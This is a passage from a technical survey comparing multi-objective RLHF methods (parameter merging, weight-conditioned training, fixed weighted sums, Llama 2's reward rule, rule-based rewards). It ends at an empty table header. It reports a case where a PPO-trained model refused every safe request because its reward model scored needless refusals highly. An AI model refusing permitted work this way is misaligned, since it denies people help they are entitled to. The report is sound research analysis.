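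The experts must use the same set of tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. With weights of (0.75, 0.1, 0.15), the combination solved 45.1% of coding problems and 44% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% and 33% for the coding model alone. With equal weights, it solved only 22.0% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models by itself. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this combination because the coding model came from supervised fine-tuning, and a developer would have to find good weights by testing.

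### When should averaging parameters fail?

Rewarded Soups, which averages the experts' parameters, approximates MOD with less computation, and MOD itself approximates MORLHF. A language model computes a score called a logit for each token, and the token probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Averaging the experts' logits is therefore the same as multiplying their probabilities, as MOD does. If the experts' parameters are close together, the logits change almost linearly between them, so averaging parameters nearly averages logits. Rame and colleagues show that the error grows with the square of the distance between the experts. In their image-captioning tests, averaging the models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters but took twice the computation per caption.

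Averaging should therefore fail when experts are far apart. Experts that don't share a starting model are the extreme case, but strongly conflicting rewards can also drive experts apart. Results from Rame and colleagues fit this. When they trained captioning models on pairs of automatic quality measures, Rewarded Soups did best relative to MORLHF on similar measures and worse than MORLHF on a pair that included METEOR, an outlier. For image generation, it beat MORLHF on two aesthetic rewards, but its results got worse when they added a reward inversely correlated with image quality.

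Shi and colleagues prove that sometimes no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy, even if every expert is ideal. They also give an example from transformers, where attention layers multiply two matrices, so flipping the sign of both has no effect on the output. Averaging a layer with its flipped copy sets both matrices to zero. Training from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, but the example shows that averaging two models with identical behaviour can still produce a bad model.

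A subtler failure occurs when the objectives are sensitive to different parameters. Suppose each score falls off as a quadratic function around its expert, and $\eta_m^j$ measures how quickly objective $m$ suffers when parameter $j$ moves. With two objectives, the best value of parameter $j$ is

$$\theta^j = \frac{w_1\eta_1^j\,\theta_1^j + w_2\eta_2^j\,\theta_2^j}{w_1\eta_1^j + w_2\eta_2^j}.$$

If one objective is more sensitive to a parameter, its expert should get more weight for that parameter, but Rewarded Soups uses the same proportions for every parameter. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other, and an equal average of the two models scores 0.75 on both. According to a bound by Rame and colleagues, the best possible weighted sum of the scores is at most 0.78 if the sensitivities differ by no more than a factor of 2, but could be as high as 0.92 if they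 differ by a factor of 10.

### Bone Soups: training the experts on mixtures

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, reduce this loss by training the experts closer to the middle of the front. With two objectives, one expert might learn from rewards weighted (0.7, 0.3) and the other from rewards weighted (0.3, 0.7). Call the larger number the skew, $s$. The merging coefficients $\boldsymbol\lambda$ then have to make the experts' training weights add up to the weights the user wants:

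$$\begin{pmatrix} s & 1-s\\ 1-s & s\end{pmatrix}\boldsymbol\lambda = \mathbf{w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{w_1-(1-s)}{2s-1},\quad \lambda_2 = 1-\lambda_1.$$

For $s = 0.7$ and $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.4)$, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25, since $0.75\times0.7 + 0.25\times0.3 = 0.6$. Rewarded Soups is the case $s = 1$, where $\boldsymbol\lambda = \mathbf{w}$.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has just two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and the rewards

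$$r_1 = -(u-1)^2-(v-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(u-3)^2-4(v+1)^2.$$

With equal weights, the best model is (2, −0.6). Rewarded Soups gives (2, 0), while experts with a skew of 0.6 give about (2, −0.58). The table extends the example to other skews and to a user who cares only about the first reward. Each loss is how far the weighted sum falls below the best possible value.

| Skew | Loss at w = (0.5, 0.5) | Loss at w = (1, 0) | Coefficients at w = (1, 0) |
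|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Rewarded Soups) | 0.90 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.33, −0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.75, −0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 3, −2 |

Bone Soups improves results at intermediate weights but worsens them at the extremes. To reach weights outside the range its experts were trained on, it has to extrapolate by subtracting a fraction of one expert's parameters from a multiple of the other's.

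The published gains on real models are substantial. The table shows hypervolumes, where higher is better. The scales differ between tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Objectives | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Xie and colleagues | Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
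| Xie and colleagues | Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Lee and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 8.79 | not tested | 9.48 |
| Lee and colleagues | Helpfulness and humour | 5.54 | not tested | 6.98 |
| Lee and colleagues | Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.92 | not tested | 1.47 |

The results by Lee and colleagues are more convincing. Xie and colleagues add a final step that moves the merged model further from the supervised model, to $\theta + \alpha(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. This has about the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1+\alpha$ when the parameter changes are small, so it gains reward partly by weakening the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues omitted this step because the released code tuned $\alpha$ on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soups still came out ahead.

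Steadier training may explain some of the advantage. In the question-answering experiments by Xie and colleagues, an expert trained only on factuality drifted quickly from the reference model, and its run stopped early. Experts trained mainly on factuality, with some weight on the other rewards, ended up more factual. The merging coefficients also matter. Merging the mixed experts with $\mathbf{w}$ itself as the coefficients gave worse results for factuality and completeness than Rewarded Soups.

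The skew is the method's weak point. Xie and colleagues choose it by training with skews of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps, and they selected 0.6 for all three pairs of question-answering objectives. When Lee and colleagues varied the skew on an assistant task, the front collapsed at some values, especially 0.6. This may be because experts trained on (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have nearly the same reward, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference between them. Covering the range from (0, 1) to (1, 0) requires moving five times the distance between the two experts, which magnifies that noise. In a more extreme test by Shi and colleagues, averaging parameters with coefficients of 5 and −4 produced a model that repeated a single word, although MOD with the same weights still wrote fluent text. A skew of 0.7 or 0.8 looks safer, particularly for users who want settings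 near the ends of the range.

Bone Soups trains every expert on all the reward models, so replacing one reward model means retraining every expert, not just one as when each expert has its own reward model.

### Comparisons with a run for every weight vector

Rewarded Soups, which merges separately trained experts, often comes close to MORLHF but tends to fall behind when the objectives conflict. In their 2024 tests of Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues found MORLHF consistently ahead of Rewarded Soups. In 2025, Xie and colleagues found that MORLHF's Pareto front dominated that of Rewarded Soups on question answering with three objectives. These results are consistent with the near-ties in the original 2023 Rewarded Soups paper, which came mostly from rewards that hardly conflict.

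MOD and Bone Soups did better than Rewarded Soups. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, MOD had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups for every pair drawn from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. MOD was generally ahead of MORLHF on Reddit summaries but behind it on harmlessness and humour. In Xie and colleagues' tests, however, MOD was at most 2% ahead of Rewarded Soups in hypervolume and slightly behind on helpfulness and humour, so its advantage may depend on how well the experts were trained.

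For question answering, Xie and colleagues report that Bone Soups came close to MORLHF on factuality and relevance and surpassed it on the other two pairs of objectives and on all three together. Their hypervolumes exaggerate the lead, because extra points on a front add to its hypervolume. For factuality and relevance, Bone Soups scores 0.35 and MORLHF 0.27, but the Bone Soups front has eleven points and the MORLHF front has only two, so the plotted fronts are better evidence. The 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues doesn't settle which method is better, because it plots MORLHF but gives no hypervolume for it.

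When merged experts outperform MORLHF, either the MORLHF runs fell short of their optimum or the merged models moved further from the reference model, a shift that plots of reward alone don't show. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also reduces some of the randomness of individual runs.

They also propose combining the two approaches. A developer could train experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), add one MORLHF run at (0.5, 0.5), and average only neighbouring models, which lie closer together than the two experts do. In the two-parameter example, this cuts the loss at weights of (0.75, 0.25) from 0.72 to 0.21 without extrapolation. It takes three training runs, compared with eleven for the grid.

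## Can one model be trained to follow any weights it is given?

A developer can train one model on many trade-offs, giving it the weight vector as an input, and then change the balance after release just by changing the input. Merging experts, by contrast, produces intermediate trade-offs that no training run optimised.

### Averaging over many weight vectors

MORLHF maximises a weighted sum for one $\mathbf{w}$. Training a weight-conditioned model means drawing many weight vectors from a distribution $p$ and maximising the average result:

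$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The model receives $\mathbf{w}$ as an input, and the same $\mathbf{w}$ sets the weights in the reward for its response. If the network is flexible enough, it can maximise the inner expectation separately for every $\mathbf{w}$, so the best possible model behaves like the ideal MORLHF policy for every $\mathbf{w}$ that can be drawn from $p$.

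A real network may instead learn to give the same responses at every setting. The average reward then depends only on the average weights, so training produces an equal-weight model if $p$ is symmetric. For example, the earlier responses A, B and C score (2, 0), (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 2). If $\beta = 0.2$ and training alternates between weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), a model that ignores the weights gets an average weighted score of 1.12, and one that follows them gets 1.55. If training alternates between (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), following the weights raises the score only from 1.12 to 1.13. Training therefore strongly rewards responding to large differences in the weights but barely rewards responding to small ones.

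### Target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) approximates this goal with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues scored every response in an existing dataset with each reward model and rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then wrote the scores, rounded to one decimal place, into the prompt and trained Llama-2-7B to reproduce the response. Bad responses are useful too, because the model learns from them what kinds of responses get low scores.

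Few responses in the dataset score highly on several objectives, so RiC generates more. It prompts the model for the maximum score on every objective but one, and a random score on that one. After generating and scoring 20,000 responses, it discards those that fall in the bottom 70% on every objective and fine-tunes on the rest, along with responses from the original dataset that pass the same filter.

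RiC then converts a user's weights into target scores. With $M$ objectives, the target for any objective with a weight of at least $1/M$ is the highest score in its range. For an objective with a smaller weight $w_m$, the target is a fraction $Mw_m$ of the way up its range. Weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness therefore give targets of the maximum harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 40% of the way up its range. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, which may be impossible to achieve together. RiC never maximises the weighted sum, so its results depend on how well the model generalises to combinations of targets that were rare in training.

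In the 2024 experiments, RiC's front was better than those of MORLHF and Rewarded Soups, especially for summaries. Some of its lead on summaries probably came from starting with the base model, which already scored well on faithfulness. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from a supervised fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning had lowered that score.

### Weights in the model's parameters

Panacea, also from 2024, puts the weights into LoRA, the small trainable additions to a frozen model. For each adapted matrix, it uses

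$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} + s\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,u_{k+m}v_{k+m}^{\top}.$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, and each $u v^{\top}$ is the product of two trainable vectors. The first $k = 8$ products are the same for every user, and each of the other $M$ has a strength proportional to one weight. In every training step, the method draws a weight vector, inserts it into all the matrices and trains on the weighted sum. The scale $s$ is learned separately for each matrix. Learning the scale matters because the strengths of the shared products were often between 0.01 and 0.00001, and every fixed scale in *Panacea*'s experiments gave a much worse front.

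Panacea's parameters change linearly with the weights, as in Rewarded Soups. But Panacea also trains at points along the line, so the parameters can adjust until the intermediate models work well. With RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was 915 for one Llama model and 840 for another, compared with 517 and 519 for Rewarded Soups. With DPO the differences were much smaller, the largest being 0.337 compared with 0.318. The paper also proves that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, but the proof assumes that the model can reach the best weighted sum for every $\mathbf{w}$, and whether it can is most of what a developer would want to know.

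*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces a newer method, LambdaMix, which trains one LoRA adapter per objective and adds the adapters in proportion to the weights. It trains all the adapters together with GRPO, starting at equal weights and gradually including more extreme ones. At intermediate weights, the combined reward updates every adapter, so the adapters learn to work together.

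Their experiments also tested both uses of $\mathbf{w}$, which sets the adapter mixture and weights the rewards. With Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved the full method's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores across ranges of 1.93 and 1.98 points. The ranges shrank to 0.12 and 0.11 when the team varied the adapter mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal, and to 0.14 and 0.17 when they varied the reward weights but kept the mixture equal. A model thus needs to be trained on each mixture with the matching reward weights.

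### Weights in the prompt

The simplest way to supply weights is to write them in the prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MO-ODPO. It samples a weight vector, adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" to the prompt, and generates two responses. The response with the higher weighted sum of rewards is labeled as preferred, and the model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Unlike MODPO, MO-ODPO trains on the model's own new responses and doesn't need a separate run for each set of weights. However, the loss uses only the order of the two weighted sums, so a small difference between them counts as much as a large one.

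The choice of $p$ turned out to matter a lot. Like several other methods, MO-ODPO draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two objectives and both parameters equal to 1, every split of the weight is equally likely, so 20% of draws give one objective a weight below 0.1. Lowering both parameters to 0.5 raises this share to 41%, and raising them to 5 cuts it to about 0.2%.

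For helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing more weights near the ends of the range gave a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, presumably because it rarely trained on balanced weights. For summaries, drawing more weights near the middle gave nearly the same trade-off at every setting, probably because the weights differed too little for the reward to encourage different behaviour. Gupta and colleagues set the Dirichlet parameter separately for each task, to 1.0 for the assistant and 0.7 for summaries.

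Multi-Objective Control (MOC) also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with PPO. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a penalty to the weighted sum:

$$c_1\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2\max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m (J_m-w_m)^2-\phi\Big).$$

Here $J_m$ is the average score on objective $m$, and $\phi$ is how far the scores may be from the weights before the penalty applies. At each step, the algorithm sets $c_1$ and $c_2$ to try to improve both terms. In a small fishing and wood-gathering simulation, ordinary PPO on a weighted sum tended to favour one activity almost entirely, while MOC's results spread along the front. The penalty can therefore help with the uneven spacing described earlier.

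Its drawback is that it treats a weight as a target score, although the two have different units. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), a model with average reward scores of 1.5 and 0.9 gets a penalty for exceeding both weights. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores changes which models the penalty favours, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Putting the weights in the prompt lets an operator use one unchanged model to serve users with different weights at the same time. But Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores, and Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary to prevent harmful outputs. An operator who limits the official weight setting also has to check what happens when users type weights into their own messages.

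### MAESTRO: more practice at difficult weights

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, changes the sampling distribution during training. Training usually maximises the average score over the weights drawn, which can neglect a small region of weights. If a change gains 0.1 points at 90% of the weights drawn and loses 0.1 at the other 10%, the average rises by 0.08, so training favours the change. A perfectly flexible model would not have to trade one region for another, but a real one with limited training might.

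MAESTRO writes the weights as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds a short description of each objective. It starts with Dirichlet parameters $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a weight vector for each of 8 prompts, generates the responses and scores them.
2. It replaces each score with an approximate rank within the batch and adds the ranks with the response's weights to get $R_j$.
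3. It changes the Dirichlet parameters to make weights with a low $R_j$ more common.
4. It draws weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution, generates responses and trains the model with PPO on the ordinary weighted sum of scores.

For the third step, MAESTRO computes

$$g_m=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{j,m}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_m]\big),\qquad \alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m e^{-\eta g_m},$$

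where $w_{j,m}$ is the weight on objective $m$ for response $j$, $\bar R$ is the batch average and $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives. If responses with a high weight on objective $m$ do worse than average, $g_m$ is negative and $\alpha_m$ rises. MAESTRO keeps each parameter between 0.001 and 100, so the distribution can't shrink to a single point.

In a shortened example with two responses, the weights (0.9, 0.1) give $R = 0.7$ and (0.5, 0.5) give $R = 0.3$. With $\alpha = (1, 1)$, the expected value of $\log w_m$ is −1. Averaging over the two responses gives $g = (0.059, -0.161)$, and the new parameters are (0.994, 1.016). The average weight on the second objective rises only from 0.5 to 0.505, so the distribution changes slowly.

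Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed Dirichlet distributions on HH-RLHF. Of the three, drawing mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives, which suggests that its main benefit is that developers don't have to choose a distribution.

However, a weighted score can be low because the objectives conflict, even when more training wouldn't help. In the example with responses A, B and C, the ideal policy earns 1.99 when all the weight is on one objective but only 1.12 at equal weights. MAESTRO would therefore tend to train on balanced weights more often even if the model had nothing left to learn there. Comparing each score with the best achievable score would be a better guide, but finding that best score would require the separate runs that MAESTRO avoids.

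### How to measure a front

With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Each model dominates the rectangle between its scores and the reference point, and overlaps count once. In the first section's example, models A, B and D scored (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9). Measured from (0, 0), they cover an area of $3\times 9 + 4\times 6 + 2\times 2 = 55$. Model C, at (5, 5), adds nothing because B dominates it.

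Hypervolume can't show whether a model follows its weights. Suppose a conditioned model behaves like A at weights of (0.8, 0.2), like B at (0.5, 0.5) and like D at (0.2, 0.8). Its weighted scores are 7.6, 6.5 and 7.8. If it instead behaved like D at (0.8, 0.2) and like A at (0.2, 0.8), the hypervolume would still be 55, but the weighted scores would be 4.2, 6.5 and 3.4.

This error shows up in two other measures. The average weighted score, which papers often call the inner product, falls from 7.3 to 4.7. The worst-served return, which is the lowest weighted score at any tested setting, falls from 6.5 to 3.4. Some papers also report the gap between the best and worst weighted scores, but a small gap does not mean that a model follows the weights. A model that always behaved like B would have a gap of 0.6, compared with 1.3 for the model that follows the weights correctly.

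The reference point also affects the results. Lee and colleagues place it slightly below the worst score of any method on each objective, so including one very poor method raises every method's hypervolume. A 10% larger hypervolume does not mean that responses are 10% better.

### MAESTRO against merged experts

The table shows Lee and colleagues' averages over five training runs with different random seeds. They used BeaverTails for the two assistant tasks and Reddit posts for summaries. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

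| Method | Hypervolume: harmless–helpful | Hypervolume: humour–helpful | Hypervolume: summary–faithful | Worst-served: harmless–helpful | Worst-served: humour–helpful | Worst-served: summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **8.87** | **1.48** | **0.76** | **1.08** | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 | **−0.18** |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
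| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

On the assistant tasks, MAESTRO's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds, and it is the only conditioned model in the comparison that beats merged experts there. Panacea and RiC have lower hypervolumes than Rewarded Soups, so training on many weights doesn't guarantee a better front.

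On summarisation, MAESTRO's hypervolume was level with that of Bone Soups, since the difference of 0.01 is far smaller than MAESTRO's standard deviation of 0.11. Its average weighted score was 0.60, behind Panacea at 0.67 and Bone Soups at 0.65, and its worst-served return was lower than those of three other methods. The summarisation objectives barely conflict, so a conditioned model has little to learn from the weights.

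The comparison with MORLHF, the method all of these try to replace, is less precise. MAESTRO's fronts match or exceed MORLHF's in the plots, but the tables don't include MORLHF, possibly because five seeds at eleven settings would have required 55 MORLHF runs for each pair of objectives. The plots suggest that MAESTRO is about as good as MORLHF, but they don't show how much of any difference is due to chance.

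### Can a shared model match separate ones?

A conditioned model gets much less training at each setting than a model trained for that setting alone. One MORLHF run on BeaverTails uses about 30,000 prompts to train for a single weight vector. If a conditioned model uses the same prompts with evenly spread weights, only about 3,000 of them have a weight within 0.05 of any given setting. It can match MORLHF only if training at one setting also improves the model at others.

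One model could plausibly learn to follow any weights because many skills, such as answering clearly or recognising a dangerous request, are useful at every setting. The best policies for neighbouring weights are also similar. The model may need to learn only when to use each kind of response, not how to write it.

*Panacea* reports a better and smoother front than eleven separately trained models and attributes it to this kind of transfer. Some of the separate runs probably stopped short of their optimum, as in the cases where merged experts outperform MORLHF. The advantage may shrink if each separate run gets more training, but it still matters in practice because developers rarely train to the optimum.

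Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO performed about as well as five separate models trained with online DPO, which together used 2.5 times as much computation. With Qwen3.5-9B at equal weights, LambdaMix outperformed two models trained separately for those weights. It scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the stronger of the two scored 5.04 and 7.75. However, LambdaMix had two adapters and each separate model had one, so LambdaMix was also somewhat more flexible.

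Sharing should work less well when the trainable part of the model is small and different weights require very different behaviour. It also works less well when the objectives barely conflict, as in the summarisation case described earlier, where separate MORLHF models still spread out more than MAESTRO. Each separate model learns from its own reward and doesn't also have to learn the effect of an instruction.

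The KL penalty can also limit a shared model. Suppose the model hasn't yet learned to respond to the weights, and the average weight on each of two objectives is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, one point of helpfulness multiplies a response's odds by $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, compared with $e^{5} \approx 148$ for an expert trained only on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues found that halving $\beta$ improved MAESTRO's fronts for two objectives. They also loosened a limit on the total KL divergence in those runs, so halving $\beta$ may not explain all of the improvement.

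### Do the results hold outside the original papers?

Most conditioned methods did best in the paper that introduced them. Other teams' tests were often less favourable.

| Method | Original paper | Test by another team |
|---|---|---|
| RiC | Better front than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups | Lee and colleagues: lowest hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness |
| Panacea | Better front than Rewarded Soups and eleven separate models | Lee and colleagues: lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs |
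| MO-ODPO | Better trade-offs than merged experts and RiC | Lee and colleagues: little change across weights |
| MOC | Higher hypervolume than MORLHF, RiC and Rewarded Soups | Karouzos and Aletras: lower hypervolume and narrower range than LambdaMix |

MO-ODPO's results can depend heavily on the setting. Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of PaLM 2, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method with LoRA on Llama-2-7B and tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and Dirichlet parameters. The front stayed collapsed, and extra passes through the data improved the scores slightly without spreading them out. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their setting, because MO-ODPO can learn a trade-off only if the starting model already produces responses that differ on both objectives.

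MO-ODPO's original results are also limited because each came from a single run. Its models tended to write longer responses, and a small penalty on length brought the fronts much closer together, although MO-ODPO stayed ahead. Gemini 1.0 Ultra also judged its responses better than those of each baseline, so its advantage didn't depend entirely on the training rewards.

MOC's reported lead over MORLHF partly reflects the number of settings tested, eleven for MOC and five for MORLHF. He and colleagues report hypervolumes of 14.18 for MOC and 6.77 for MORLHF on humour and helpfulness, and 10.22 and 9.05 on harmlessness and helpfulness. On a straight front measured from its corner, eleven evenly spaced points have a hypervolume 20% larger than five, even if the responses are no better. That could account for the whole 13% lead on harmlessness and helpfulness, but not for the doubled hypervolume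 on humour and helpfulness. He and colleagues also tried weights that were absent from training and saw no obvious drop in quality, so MOC had not simply memorised its eleven settings.

In Karouzos and Aletras's tests, the other conditioned models hardly responded to the weights. With Qwen3.5-9B, putting the weights in the prompt moved helpfulness by 0.30 points and harmlessness by 0.38, compared with nearly 2 points for LambdaMix. This method's hypervolume was 0.776, compared with 0.874 for LambdaMix. These models may have needed more training. Each was trained on 32,000 responses, at a tenth of the learning rate Lee and colleagues used, and Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO's front was narrow after one pass through the data and widened later. The comparison does not include MAESTRO.

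On Olmo 3 7B, LambdaMix had a lower hypervolume than a method that routes between separately trained experts on both tasks tested. LambdaMix did best on mathematics problems with formatting instructions when the model was larger. With Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness steadily increased accuracy from 47% to 95%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%.

Developers know their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the alternatives. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same settings for MAESTRO and the merged experts, and by testing MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates. MAESTRO had the better front at all three, so its lead over Bone Soups is more convincing than its lead over Panacea, which the team had to reimplement.

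Most of these comparisons also use the same reward models for training and testing. Lee and colleagues rescored the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but RiC's front collapsed. Lee and colleagues suggest that RiC learned to reproduce the particular scores in its prompts, not the qualities those scores were meant to measure. When Luo and colleagues tested RiC on helpfulness and humour, it produced a smooth, evenly spread front, so the collapse may not occur with every set of objectives.

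Good averages can also hide odd behaviour on single prompts. When Karouzos and Aletras asked LambdaMix about manipulative marketing techniques, the harmlessness score of its response fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the helpfulness weight increased from 0 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at a weight of 1. A developer who offers users a range of weights should therefore test individual responses across the whole range.

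## When is a fixed weighted sum good enough?

A developer that offers everyone the same assistant needs only one good trade-off between objectives, so fixing the weights during training is not a drawback if they are the right weights.

### The case for fixing the trade-off

A fixed trade-off is easier to test. A team can check one model on thousands of prompts and release exactly that model, whereas a model with adjustable reward weights has to pass those checks at every available setting.

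Fixing the weights also spares users a decision they might make badly. Gans's theorem about lost flexibility assumes a selector that always picks the best response. The same paper shows that when people find it hard to turn detailed probabilities into a good decision, building a preference into the system can serve them better than leaving them to apply it afterwards. This result concerns predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, not chat, but users would probably have the same difficulty with reward weights, since few could guess how an assistant's answers change when a weight moves from 0.6 to 0.8.

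Misuse is a more serious concern, because users who control the harmlessness weight can turn it down. Yang and colleagues write in their paper on Rewards-in-Context (RiC) that every conditional training method has this problem, and they recommend additional checks and filters. With a harmlessness weight of zero, MORLHF only ignores harm, while their method targets the lowest harmlessness score in its training data.

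An operator can set a minimum weight on harmlessness. With two objectives, a minimum of 0.4 keeps RiC's harmlessness target at least 80% of the way up its range. But the minimum can't be enforced once the model's parameters are public, because users can then set the weight themselves. Someone with the parameters of a fixed model can also retrain it, but retraining takes more work than changing a weight.

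### When a fixed weight turns out to be wrong

However, some users need different balances, like the primary school and the security company in the earlier example. A fixed weight can also be wrong for everyone, and the developer may find out only after paying for the training run.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a late discovery of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons, of which only 1% were safety data, and then ran PPO. The model refused every safe request in their evaluation set. Too few of the comparisons for safe requests showed a refusal as the worse response, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The fault was in the labels rather than in a weight, but a bad weight can go unnoticed for just as long.

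Some of these errors can be found before PPO. The team later plotted the reward model's average scores for refusals and for helpful answers to safe requests, and the two were nearly equal. Making the same plot before PPO would have revealed the problem without a training run, though it would not reveal faults that appear only when the policy starts to exploit the reward.

A weight-conditioned model offers another safeguard, even for a developer that wants a single public setting. The developer can train the model on many weights, let people compare its answers at several of them, and release only the best setting. With Panacea, for example, the developer can insert the chosen weights into the parameter matrices and release the result as an ordinary model. Users then can't lower any of the weights, and the developer doesn't have to guess the right ones before training.

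### Llama 2 switched between two scores

Developers' own papers show several ways of combining rewards, and many of them are not plain weighted sums. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, used one reward model for safety, $R_s$, and one for helpfulness, $R_h$. Both gave scores from 0 to 1, and a rule chose between them:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

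The tag marked prompts that might provoke an unsafe response. Meta then applied an inverse sigmoid to the scores, normalised them, and subtracted the KL penalty. In effect, the weights were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the prompt and the response.

Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 by testing it as a filter. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the threshold were unsafe, but the filter caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Meta's description of the rule includes no comparison with a weighted sum.

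The rule stops helpfulness from compensating for a very low safety score. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. However, the reward doesn't depend on helpfulness on tagged prompts, so a safe, useful answer gets no more reward than an equally safe refusal. On untagged prompts, making a response safer can also lower its reward. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.05, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

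### OpenAI fitted the weights to a ranking

The main method of Mu and colleagues does use a weighted sum. It adds scores for specific rules to a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The others estimate the probability that the response belongs to broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse outright or decline with empathy.

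The team did not choose the weights $w_i$ directly. It wrote rules for ranking responses, generated four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and fitted the weights by minimising the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^-) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y^+)\big),$$

where $y^+$ ranks above $y^-$. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to a harmful answer and 1 point to an ideal refusal, and the only feature equals 1 for the refusal and 0 for the harmful answer. The loss is then $\max(0, 3-w)$, which reaches zero at $w=3$. If the helpfulness model gave the harmful answer 5 points, the weight would have to be 5. The fit therefore adapts to the scale of the reward model, and nobody has to say how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so a developer can repeat it for every new reward model.

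Mu and colleagues also tested weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, and then the same weights multiplied by ten. The table here gives their results for medium-sized models. The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of its first two results columns, so the table here follows the appendix's text.

| Reward used in PPO | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
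|---|---|---|---|
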